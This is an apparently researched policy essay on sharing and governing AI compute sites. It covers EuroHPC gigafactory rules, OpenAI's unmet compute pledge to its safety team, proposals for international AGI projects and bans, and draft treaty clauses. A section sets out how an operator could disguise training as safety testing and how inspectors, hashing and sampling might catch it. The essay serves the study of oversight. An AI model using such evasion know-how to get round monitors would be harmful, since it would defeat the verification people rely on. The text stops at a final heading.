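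The rules on outsiders are stricter. Companies and other bodies from states outside EuroHPC face restriction or exclusion from a consortium if their participation would go against the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". In principle, a country can avoid this by signing a cooperation agreement. The call for bids may also admit bodies from other countries that meet requirements for protecting security and classified information. Users from outside the EU must meet the same conditions as consortium members. If an access agreement with a foreign body might raise concerns, the Commission and the states that funded the site must approve it first.

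"Security" at least refers to a harm that someone could describe and check. "Autonomy" is closer to the American official's remark that Anthropic and OpenAI are "American companies", because it is a reason that never expires. Some European firms want an even stricter rule. In a March letter, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, and a partner organisation urged EuroHPC to reject any consortium controlled by large non-European cloud companies. That would not make the sites independent, because the chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

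For a shared site, the treatment of outsiders matters less than the risk that larger contributors will dominate smaller ones. When the board makes decisions about the public body that oversees a gigafactory, each participating state's vote is proportional to the money it has committed to that site. Decisions need 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. A small contributor gets little machine time and little influence, whereas each Consultative Party to the Antarctic Treaty has one vote. But the small contributor's machine time is written into an agreement, which gives it more protection than the four excluded members of the invented data centre had.

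### What Norway and Britain agreed in November

On November 12, 2026, the British and Norwegian ministers for AI signed a joint statement in Oslo. *Norway and Britain's AI Pact* (Teige, 2026) describes it as a pledge to explore joint testing of AI, which is slightly more than the ministers promised in the signed text.

In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers "committed to explore" cooperation between AISI and AI Norway, a national hub within Norway's digitalisation agency. The two would share best practice on security, testing and evaluation, as well as knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced models. They would also look for other practical ways to work together, which could eventually include joint tests.

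The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on each country's laws and available resources. It does not set up a test site, guarantee either country computing time, or give Norway access to models that developers lend to AISI. Norway's government wants a more detailed memorandum of understanding to follow, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

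The part on computing might matter more for ownership. The ministers will explore "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets", which could mean that one country's machines are housed in the other. If Britain put publicly owned chips in a Norwegian data centre, Norway would have sovereignty over the site, Britain would own the chips and a company might control physical access. The statement doesn't specify who could close such a site or who would get priority in using it.

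### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A reservation for safety work can also fail if the people who control the machines ignore it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team never received anything close to that amount. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that it got a much smaller share of the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned.

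The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The exact figure is uncertain, but the evidence that the team got far less than it expected is fairly strong.

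The wording of OpenAI's promise made it hard to enforce. One source said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the computing time in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before disbanding it and still not have broken the promise.

The promise also covered only chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's capacity doubles every year, reserving a fifth of its first-year capacity for each of four years sets aside only about 5% of its total compute over that period, even if the company delivers every reserved hour.

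According to Kahn's sources, the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips when Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, left. A reservation that depends on one executive's standing gives its users little security. The EU's rules provide more security because they define the contribution that earns machine time and require an annual audit of how that time is used.

OpenAI allowed its Superalignment team to use its machines but gave most of the computing time to other work. Members of a shared site could not detect this kind of failure just by checking whether every closure was justified. They would also need to compare the hours they had reserved for safety with the hours that safety teams received.

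### How computing power differs from land

Germany and South Korea can keep stations two kilometres apart in Antarctica for decades without using up each other's ground. But two users cannot both have full use of the same chip in the same hour, and a replacement hour next year may come too late for a decision about releasing a model.

Hardware also loses value within years. EuroHPC will own its part of a gigafactory for at least five years. Over five years, the four halls of the hypothetical data centre provide 240 hall-months of use, and closing one hall for eighteen months removes 18 of them, or 7.5%. The laboratory would have had about a fifth of that time anyway, so the other four members together lose 6% of the centre's lifetime capacity. That seems modest, although an hour on new chips is worth more than an hour on old ones.

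A computing hall's building and power connection stay useful after its chips become obsolete. A temporary advantage could therefore become lasting when the owners replace the chips, especially if the laboratory that runs the hall designs the new system around its own tests. The EU's regulation partly addresses this by extending EuroHPC's share, or its right to buy time, after a substantial upgrade. If the consortium later takes over EuroHPC's part, the EU receives the remaining value of that part in machine time.

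Another difference is that excluded members can build a replacement almost anywhere with enough power and cooling, whereas there is only one South Pole. This should limit what a data centre's operator can demand. But building takes money and time. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants its gigafactories to work by mid-2028, about two years after the call for bids. Members that left a shared centre would have to manage without comparable machines in the meantime, and they would still need American chips unless another supplier caught up.

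The results of the work and the skills people gain from it can outlast the machines. A model's weights can run on newer chips, and engineers who have learned to test one dangerous model can apply that experience to the next. The laboratory can share its findings and train the other members' staff without losing its own knowledge, though it would lose its lead. To refuse to share findings or provide training, it therefore needs a specific reason other than a shortage of machine time, such as the risk of helping an attacker.

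Taking over a shared computing site for the long term would thus mean keeping control of what stays valuable as the chips change. The operator would always go first in the queue, choose the next generation of hardware, and have the only test results and the only staff able to run the tests. It could keep most of these advantages after reopening the hall. The other four members would get their machine time back but would still have to ask the laboratory whether the next model was dangerous.

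## Proposals for one international AI project that shuts out all others

Some proposed treaties, none of them adopted, would let only one body, or nobody, train the most capable AI models anywhere in the world. Their proponents worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and about superintelligence, which would far surpass people. They fear that competing developers could lose control of superintelligence.

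Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also proposes a monopoly, but one run like a company, with the United States as majority shareholder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would for now ban everyone from doing the most dangerous training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

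All three designs limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer can use to train a model. The consortium paper and the 2025 draft agreement both suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 of these chips would reach it in under three hours and Forethought's limit in about four months.

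| | Multinational AGI Consortium | Forethought's project | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins | Nine founding states; other states and companies can buy shares | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China |
| Votes | No rule | By shareholding, with 52% for the United States | The United States and China must agree |
| Who may train above the limit | The consortium | The project, and developers it approves | Nobody, apart from authorised exceptions |
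| Benefits | Scientific results and later profits for all members | Profits in proportion to investment, and some shares for other countries | Continued use of chips and existing AI |
| Inspection | Members check one another's enforcement | Oversight of approved training | Continuous monitoring of large clusters, and inspections of suspected sites |
| Outsiders | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment | Some profits and access if they obey the limit; no AI-related trade if they don't | No AI chips; sanctions and, as a last resort, force against work on superintelligence |

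### A laboratory with a monopoly

The consortium would work in one highly secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Member states would make cloud computing companies block larger training runs everywhere else. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and move on to stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. If it couldn't prove that, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

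*Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, would give the consortium an "exclusive mandate" for critical research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) sets out the limit on training as a treaty, with protections for whistleblowers and a commitment to avoid an AI arms race.

Any state could join the consortium, but joining would not give it access to the most advanced research. The consortium would select researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, while trying to include many nationalities. The researchers would work in separate groups, and the consortium would vet their findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. This vetting makes sense because a method that makes a small model safer and more efficient might also make a large one more dangerous. But most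 members would be excluded much as the four governments were shut out of the data hall, although they would have agreed to it beforehand.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule, so it is unclear who would choose the researchers or decide that a model was safe. They expect the first benefits to be scientific and medical discoveries, which cost little to share. Profits from more general systems would be harder to divide, and the paper calls for a fair way to divide them but does not design one. The paper also leaves aside how governments might be brought to accept the plan and what laws would enforce it.

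### Shares and votes on the Intelsat model

The research organisation Forethought bases its plan on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

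Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On budgets, launches and a few other matters, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

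The founders of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to making AI chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would receive 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have not trained models above the limit without permission or attacked a member. The project would divide half of that 10% equally, which would give each country less than 0.03% of all shares if 180 qualified. Other states, including China, and large companies could buy the remaining 23%, but the companies would get no votes.

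The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five others would have to agree with the United States. The draft treaty text leaves out this second condition. Under that text, if companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States could make major decisions alone, because it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%.

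The plan's second safeguard is physical. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought says these measures are there in case the United States tries to take full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

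Neither of the other two designs has a comparable defence against its host. A kill switch would have given the four governments in the hypothetical data centre bargaining power, but not access to the hall or the test results. If each founder could use the switch alone, any one of nine governments could stop everyone's work.

### A ban with inspectors

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep using models they had already trained, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would report its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

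A limit on computing power alone would weaken every year, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation when the limit was set. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

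The proposed treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility with continuous monitoring. The cluster's owner would keep the chips but could use them only for permitted work.

Governments other than the two leading powers would have little say. A council of the United States and China would decide by consensus and could add members. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them and pass its own. The technical limits don't require this arrangement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but gives each party one vote in a general conference. The parties elect ten of the 15 council members, and the council makes most decisions by majority.

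The choice of council also affects inspections. Under the two-power version, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request. But both council members, the United States and China, would have to approve the request, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory, which smaller states could not do. The two powers would still watch each other through routine monitoring, satellites and whistleblowers.

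The draft goes further than the other two in dealing with outsiders. If a state seemed about to develop superintelligence and other pressure had failed, a party could sabotage that state's work, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly and stop when the danger had ended. The draft forbids permanent occupation, annexation and using the threat as a pretext to gain territory or extract resources. This provision is the closest in the three designs to Article IV, because a state could act on another's land for safety without gaining any right to it. The draft has no equally clear rule about who would own seized chips.

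### Building elsewhere

States that expect to be left out could build their own project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends this to middle-ranking states, which it calls "AI bridge powers". If they buy American or Chinese models, the supplier can restrict or withdraw them. If they use less AI to avoid that dependence, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

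The partnership would have a few core sites, and members could contribute money, machines, data or staff. It might share licences equally or in proportion to members' contributions. Its best asset would probably be people, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

The main weakness of the *Blueprint*'s plan is a lack of computing power. In the dataset it uses, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The plan also counted on five European gigafactories by 2027, but these have been delayed. The *Blueprint* argues that a partnership could still get close to the frontier with better methods and a narrower focus, and would give its members bargaining power even if it never took the lead.

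Those excluded from a single project can respond by building elsewhere only while that remains legal. A partnership that reached the frontier would break the rules of both the consortium and the 2025 draft agreement, and would need approval from Forethought's project. It would also add another competitor to the race that supporters of a single project want to end.

### Appropriation by treaty

A monopoly would take away everyone else's freedom to build an enormously valuable technology and give the proceeds mainly to its members. Forethought acknowledges this, suggesting that the United States might join to "entrench its dominance in AI by creating a monopoly" and conceding that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

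Supporters of a single project reply that safety requires a clear leader. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues that closely matched companies have little time for caution, whereas a project far ahead could slow down when it needed to. He also argues that everybody bears the risk of superhuman AI and should therefore share the benefits. He wants the project to answer to all of humanity and eventually distribute smaller versions of its models around the world.

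The danger of the work can justify stopping others from doing it, but it does not show who should own the results. In Forethought's plan, safety is a reason for the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but not for the American share of 52%. Forethought defends that share as needed to get the United States to join, which may be realistic but is an argument about bargaining power.

A ban on everyone is easier to defend because nobody gets an exclusive right, but it would not treat everyone equally. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep using them, but a newcomer could train an equally capable one only if methods improved, and the agreement restricts research on better methods. Scher and colleagues list losing the American lead as a drawback of their plan, but part of that lead would probably last for years because American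 companies had many of the largest models.

All three designs would also burden states that never agreed to them. The Antarctic Treaty does this much less, because it binds only its parties. The greater burden is defensible if a single uncontrolled AI system anywhere could kill people everywhere. But evidence of that danger then matters much more than any comparable evidence does for the Antarctic Treaty, because a state that doubts the danger would see the project as a cartel.

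### The risk that an exempt laboratory runs

If the limit on training is low enough to be clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is so high that training at that level is dangerous, the consortium faces the same danger, because a model that escapes human control will do as much harm whether a company or an international body trained it.

*We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* compares the consortium to the high-security laboratories where governments confine research on lethal pathogens. The comparison shows that exempting one kind of site can be reasonable. But biologists usually know roughly what they are trying to contain, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues themselves point out that some abilities of AI models become clear only after millions of people have used them.

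A stronger reply is that a laboratory without competitors can stop without falling behind. The consortium would not build more capable models until it had proved its existing ones safe, so it would take less risk than several companies racing one another. This argument depends on a standard of proof that people outside the consortium might not check.

The objection is more serious for Forethought's project, which would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The project would use its lead to go slowly at crucial points, but its founders would have to take the extra risk first and trust themselves to slow down later.

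The 2025 draft agreement mostly avoids the dispute over an exempt laboratory, because its exceptions would depend on the purpose of the work and would not belong permanently to one laboratory. Its technical body could authorise training above the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations or medical technology, unless the United States or China objected. But one possible condition for ending the ban is a jointly monitored project to develop more advanced AI, which would revive the dispute. By then, researchers might know more about how to control the models.

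### Founders who keep their votes

Intelsat is evidence that a dominant founder can give up power. The United States got favourable terms in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT, the American company that managed the network, lost that role by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the first agreements had not allowed. Negotiators had to protect members' existing investments, so the United States gave up control without losing the money it had put in.

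Forethought's draft copies this arrangement. Its terms are temporary, and permanent ones must follow within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes first.

Holding the talks five years after AGI could defeat their purpose, because by then the United States might no longer need its partners' money, engineers or chips. With satellites, it still needed its partners to host ground stations or let Americans build them. The draft has no provision for failed talks, and amendments need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any change with its 52%. A deadline before AGI would leave the other founders in a much better position.

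The two-power council would be harder to change or leave. The 2025 draft has no expiry date, and changes can be made at its review conferences, held every three years, only if the United States and China both agree. A state could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to remove or disable its large AI clusters. Even after leaving, it would remain a possible target of protective action.

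### A joint laboratory or an inspectorate

Some supporters of strict limits on AI oppose a joint laboratory and want an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In their view, the main problem is that nobody can enforce safety rules, and another research centre would not solve it. Unless other developers were banned, a joint laboratory would probably start years behind and become one more competitor. But a ban would require the leading companies to merge or shut down their most advanced work, which they are unlikely to accept.

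Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking finished models is too late, because a system could become dangerous during training. An inspectorate that approves and watches training runs, as in the 2025 draft, would largely address that concern. Brundage's case for a joint project is harder to address through inspection. The best security and safety engineers now work for competing organisations, so each helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most dangerous models. Inspectors would need the same scarce skills, and they could fall behind if they never built anything.

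The inspectorate handles ownership better because it needs no monopoly on models or profits, and states could keep working below the limit on their own machines. But an inspectorate can also give its controllers an advantage. Under the 2025 draft, developers in every country would submit their training code, and the technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two strongest AI powers would then see everyone else's methods, and the other parties would have no similar right.

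One of the two institutions could also follow the other. Hausenloy and colleagues say that an auditing body could complement their consortium, and Scher and colleagues might accept a joint project once the risks are under control. It makes sense to start with inspectors, because a joint laboratory that began first would be judging its own work. Inspection alone would not be enough, though, because models such as Mythos Preview can be dangerous long after training. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring what existing models do will become harder as those models become more capable.

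### What a claim freeze would add

The designs differ in how they treat what states and companies already have. The consortium paper has no rule on who would own existing models or what would happen to the consortium's discoveries if the moratorium ended. The *Blueprint* would protect members' existing intellectual property and let them share what they develop together. Under the 2025 draft, owners would keep their chips, and a party would need the owner's agreement to access a model it had not trained.

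Forethought's proposal covers lasting rights in the most detail, but it does the opposite of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which prevents activity under the treaty from creating territorial claims. The project would own its models, and by taking part, the founders would gain shares and votes that look permanent. The agreement is temporary, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

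None of the four plans includes a rule against gaining new entitlements by running the project, hosting its machines or inspecting others. In Forethought's plan, such a rule would matter most when the founders negotiated the permanent terms. The United States could not cite its years of hosting half the machines as a reason to keep its majority. A country that had obeyed the limit could not lose its place for lacking recent experience in training large models. And a state could join without conceding that the founders deserved their shares, just as Article IV lets states join the Antarctic Treaty without recognizing territorial claims.

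The freeze would fit a ban better than a monopoly. Antarctica's mining ban applies to every party. If one consortium instead had an exclusive right to mine there, Article IV would still deny it title to the ground, but it could sell the minerals. An AI consortium could likewise have no claim to permanent control and still hold the only copies of the most capable models. Divided keys and kill switches address that problem more directly than a rule about claims, provided they still work when a founder wants to keep the models for itself.

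## Treaty terms that permit exclusion without conferring ownership

Ownership of a data centre is rarely in doubt, so a treaty for a shared AI site would have to freeze something other than claims to land. The obvious candidates are claims an operator can build up by running or guarding the site. After keeping others out for eighteen months, the national laboratory in the hypothetical data centre could make four such claims. It could ask to stay first in the queue because its tests have always gone first, and to keep the hall as its permanent share of the capacity because it fitted the hall out for testing. It could also ask for extra votes because it knows the site best, and insist on deciding who sees the results because it produced and protected them.

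All four arguments base a right on past conduct, which Article IV stops states from doing with territory in Antarctica. A similar rule could cover priority, capacity, votes and control of results.

### Rights that a rule can freeze and advantages that it can't

A freeze on claims should leave some rights in place. A member that pays for more chips should get the machine time it bought, because that right doesn't depend on who occupies the data hall. An operator that pays for guards should also be able to recover its costs. The members can reimburse it through a fee that ends with the contract, rather than through priority in the queue, which tends to last longer than the service.

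The laboratory operating the hall would benefit from a freeze too. Without one, it might refuse to reopen the hall because doing so could look like an admission that the closure was unlawful. Claimants in Antarctica had a similar worry about letting foreign scientists into their sectors.

But some advantages don't depend on legal rights, such as the skill the laboratory's engineers have gained. Besides the freeze, members would need duties to share results, train one another's staff and reopen the hall on a fixed date. These duties would be harder to enforce than Article IV, which mostly declares that certain acts have no legal effect.

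### Eight draft clauses

The clauses below are a draft for a site with five member states. None comes from an existing treaty or published proposal, although several adapt ideas from the rules governing Antarctica, the Moon or the sea.

1. Existing positions. "Nothing in this agreement, and no act under it, reduces a member's title, shares, contracts, jurisdiction or legal position, or commits a member to recognising another's." The other members could allow a closure without accepting that the laboratory was entitled to one. The host state would keep its authority over the site, and companies would keep their models.

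2. No right from conduct. "Nobody gains, strengthens or loses a right to priority, capacity, votes or results by running, guarding, using or staying out of the site." The word "loses" protects the members that the operator has shut out, who could otherwise hear that they had let their rights lapse.

3. Consent, harm and means. "A member or operator may keep others out of part of the site only if four of the five members agree, their decision names the harm, and no lesser measure would prevent it. In an emergency the operator may act alone for up to 14 days, once for each test." Four votes means at least three besides that of the operator's own state. The drawback is that two members could block a closure that a dangerous test really needed. The laboratory would then have to admit observers or run the test elsewhere.

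4. Expiry. "A reservation ends after six months unless four members vote to renew it. All reservations together may not exceed a quarter of the site's hours in any year. Hours that the holder does not need return to all members." If the members disagree or simply fail to vote, the hall reopens. At the South Pole, by contrast, the restrictions stay in place until every voting state agrees to lift them.

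5. Inspection. "Inspectors from a list that all members have approved may enter any part of the site at any time, read its records and interview its staff. They report whether a reservation meets these terms and keep the secrets they see." The members should approve the list before the first closure, because an operator's government could otherwise delay an inspection by rejecting one name after another.

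6. Results. "The operator shares the results of reserved work with every member within 60 days and trains engineers from every member to run the tests. It may withhold details that would help someone cause serious harm if an inspector confirms the danger, but it must still share the conclusion." The members might learn that a model can break into a type of power-grid controller without learning how.

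7. Votes. "Each member has one vote, whatever hardware it owns and however much it uses the site."

8. Private operators. "Each member answers for what its agencies and companies do at the site as if it had acted itself." The Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space. Without such a rule, a government could ask a company to exclude a partner that the government had promised to admit.

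### A year at a site with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose the five states' centre has 100,000 accelerators in four equal halls. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the site supplies 876 million accelerator-hours. One hall supplies 219 million, or 25%, the most that the draft lets the members reserve. If the laboratory uses 60% of the reserved hours for safety tests, the other 87.6 million return to the pool.

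| Use | Accelerator-hours a year | Average number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work in three open halls | 657 million | 75,000 |
| Safety tests in the closed hall | 131.4 million | 15,000 |
| Hours returned to the members | 87.6 million | 10,000 |

Each member gets 131.4 million hours in the open halls, and an equal share of the returned time adds about 17.5 million, or 13%. But the laboratory would have to release its spare time in advance, for example every Thursday for the following week. In an average week it would release 1.68 million of its 4.2 million reserved hours. If it released them too late, the members could deduct the wasted hours from the allocation of the laboratory's own state.

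The spare machines are also inside the closed hall, where the other members can't go. The simplest solution is a swap, in which the laboratory's state does some of its ordinary work in the closed hall and gives up the same number of hours in the open ones. This keeps outsiders away from the dangerous model, but it also puts the laboratory's ordinary work and its safety tests in the same hall, so the members need good records to tell them apart.

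Before each job, the laboratory would register its purpose, the number of chips and the expected running time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses this kind of advance registration as a way to check compliance with a ban on some AI research. Registration mainly prevents accidental breaches, but it also makes deliberate ones harder to excuse, because a researcher who skips it has plainly broken the rules. The scheduler would record when the job started and stopped and which chips it used. Each month, the hours for tests, ordinary work, repairs and idle machines should add up to the hall's total of about 18.25 million.

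If the reservation began on January 1, it would end on June 30. The laboratory could ask for a renewal at the start of May, describing the harm, the hours it had used and the lesser measures it had tried. The inspectors would report at the start of June, and the members would vote in mid-June. They might well renew the reservation but reduce it to 18,000 chips, since the tests needed 15,000 on average and some weeks were busier than others. If only three members voted in favour, the laboratory would have two weeks to remove the model and its data before the hall reopened on July 1.

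### How the operator could cheat

The laboratory could label commercial training as a safety test. If it did this with 10% of its test hours, it would gain 13.1 million accelerator-hours a year. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chips, that is enough for a training run of about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the laboratory could pass that threshold even at 40% of the assumed speed.

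Inspectors could look for false labels by checking a random sample of records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the chance of catching at least one false record as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number checked. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one. The number of checks needed for a given chance of detection depends on the share of false records, not on how busy the site is.

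The formula can mislead if jobs vary in size. Suppose the laboratory ran 10,000 jobs in a year and hid all its commercial training in one large job that used 10% of the accelerator-hours. If inspectors picked 30 jobs at random, they would have a 0.3% chance of including that job. If they instead picked 30 accelerator-hours at random and examined the jobs those hours belonged to, the chance would be about 96%. They should therefore sample by machine time, though they would still have to recognise the job as commercial.

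Separating safety work from commercial work could be difficult, because some work serves both purposes. To find out whether a model can help design a pathogen, testers may train it further on biology, which could also make it a better commercial product. Nobody can tell from the logs which result the laboratory wanted. The members could remove much of the temptation by barring anyone from selling a model trained in reserved hours, unless all five had the same right to it.

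The laboratory could also run pointless tests to stop its reservation from shrinking, or let one closure expire and request another under a new name. The quarter-of-the-site limit would restrict how much of the site it could close this way, but would not prevent repeated requests. Members should therefore count earlier closures for the same harm when they vote, and should not treat a month with little testing as proof that the laboratory needs less time.

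### What inspectors can verify

An Antarctic inspector can learn a lot by walking through a station, because rusting fuel drums, empty beds and weapons are all visible. In a data hall, the cabinets that run a safety test look the same as the ones that train a commercial model, so even an inspector who opens every door cannot tell them apart by sight.

Inspectors can still use a visit to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The site then keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors check enough entries to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a serious violation. More physical access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet.

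In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Billing records and coarse power measurements are available now, but chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | Readiness | What they still would not know |
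|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the chips there? | Counting, cameras | Available now | What the chips are doing |
| Were the reserved chips busy? | Scheduler records, power meters | Available now | Whether the work was a safety test |
| Was a job training a model? | Software that recognises patterns of chip use | Available where the operator cooperates | Whether the operator had disguised the job |
| Does the operator's account match the data that left? | Hashes of network traffic | A design | What happened to data that never left |
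| Did a job do what its record says? | Running part of it again on a trusted cluster | Needs research | Why the operator ran it |

Pattern-recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that power meters could miss small jobs that fall within the sensor's margin of error. At the hypothetical site, a 2% error would be enough to hide 17.5 million accelerator-hours a year, more than the laboratory gained from its false labels.

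Watching what leaves a site may be more effective than inspecting its interior. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that came out, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Cankaya and colleagues propose something similar for data. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would compute hashes, like those Anthropic published for unrepaired flaws, of all the traffic. The operator would keep the data. An inspector could later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which would be checked at a secure facility without the inspector reading it.

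Cankaya and colleagues intend the design for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design would make it hard for the laboratory to send a secret model out over the network unnoticed, though it would not stop the laboratory from training one. Someone could still carry the model out on a drive, so the site would also need searches at the door.

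### What secrecy keeps from them

Inspectors need to see some of what the closure protects, including the model, the test questions and the results. States have rejected inspections before to avoid such disclosure. The United States turned down a way of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' confidential information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

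Some methods limit what inspectors see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise it for them. Scher describes software that reads all of an organisation's code and reports only possible violations. Both sides would have to trust the software, and inspectors would need proof that it had read everything.

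An inspector at the hypothetical site could report consistent records and finding nothing suspicious, but could not confirm that the laboratory was honest. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The most rigorous current audits of AI companies reach the first level, and the leading companies could reach the second soon, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

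People are likely to fill part of the gap. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, and the three closest to being ready come from people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. At the five-state site, engineers seconded from the other members would know fairly quickly if a "safety test" was a product in development. Their ability to recognize this is a reason to train them, in addition to fairness.

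The members would also have to decide who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, the inspectors came from an international body about 47% of the time. A joint team makes sense for five members because fewer people would see the secrets than if each government sent its own inspectors. The team would need to pay well, since international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Ten inspectors at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, a small sum compared with the billions it costs to build a site of this size.

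Inspections should be scheduled or triggered automatically, so that they do not depend on one member accusing another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand an inspection at short notice, but Scher notes that no state has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest having unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. At the shared site, the trigger could be a gap in the logs or a mismatch between power use and declared work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency makes its routine visits on a schedule, without waiting for signs of trouble. Routine visits are also less insulting to the operator because everyone expects them.

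### The September request under these terms

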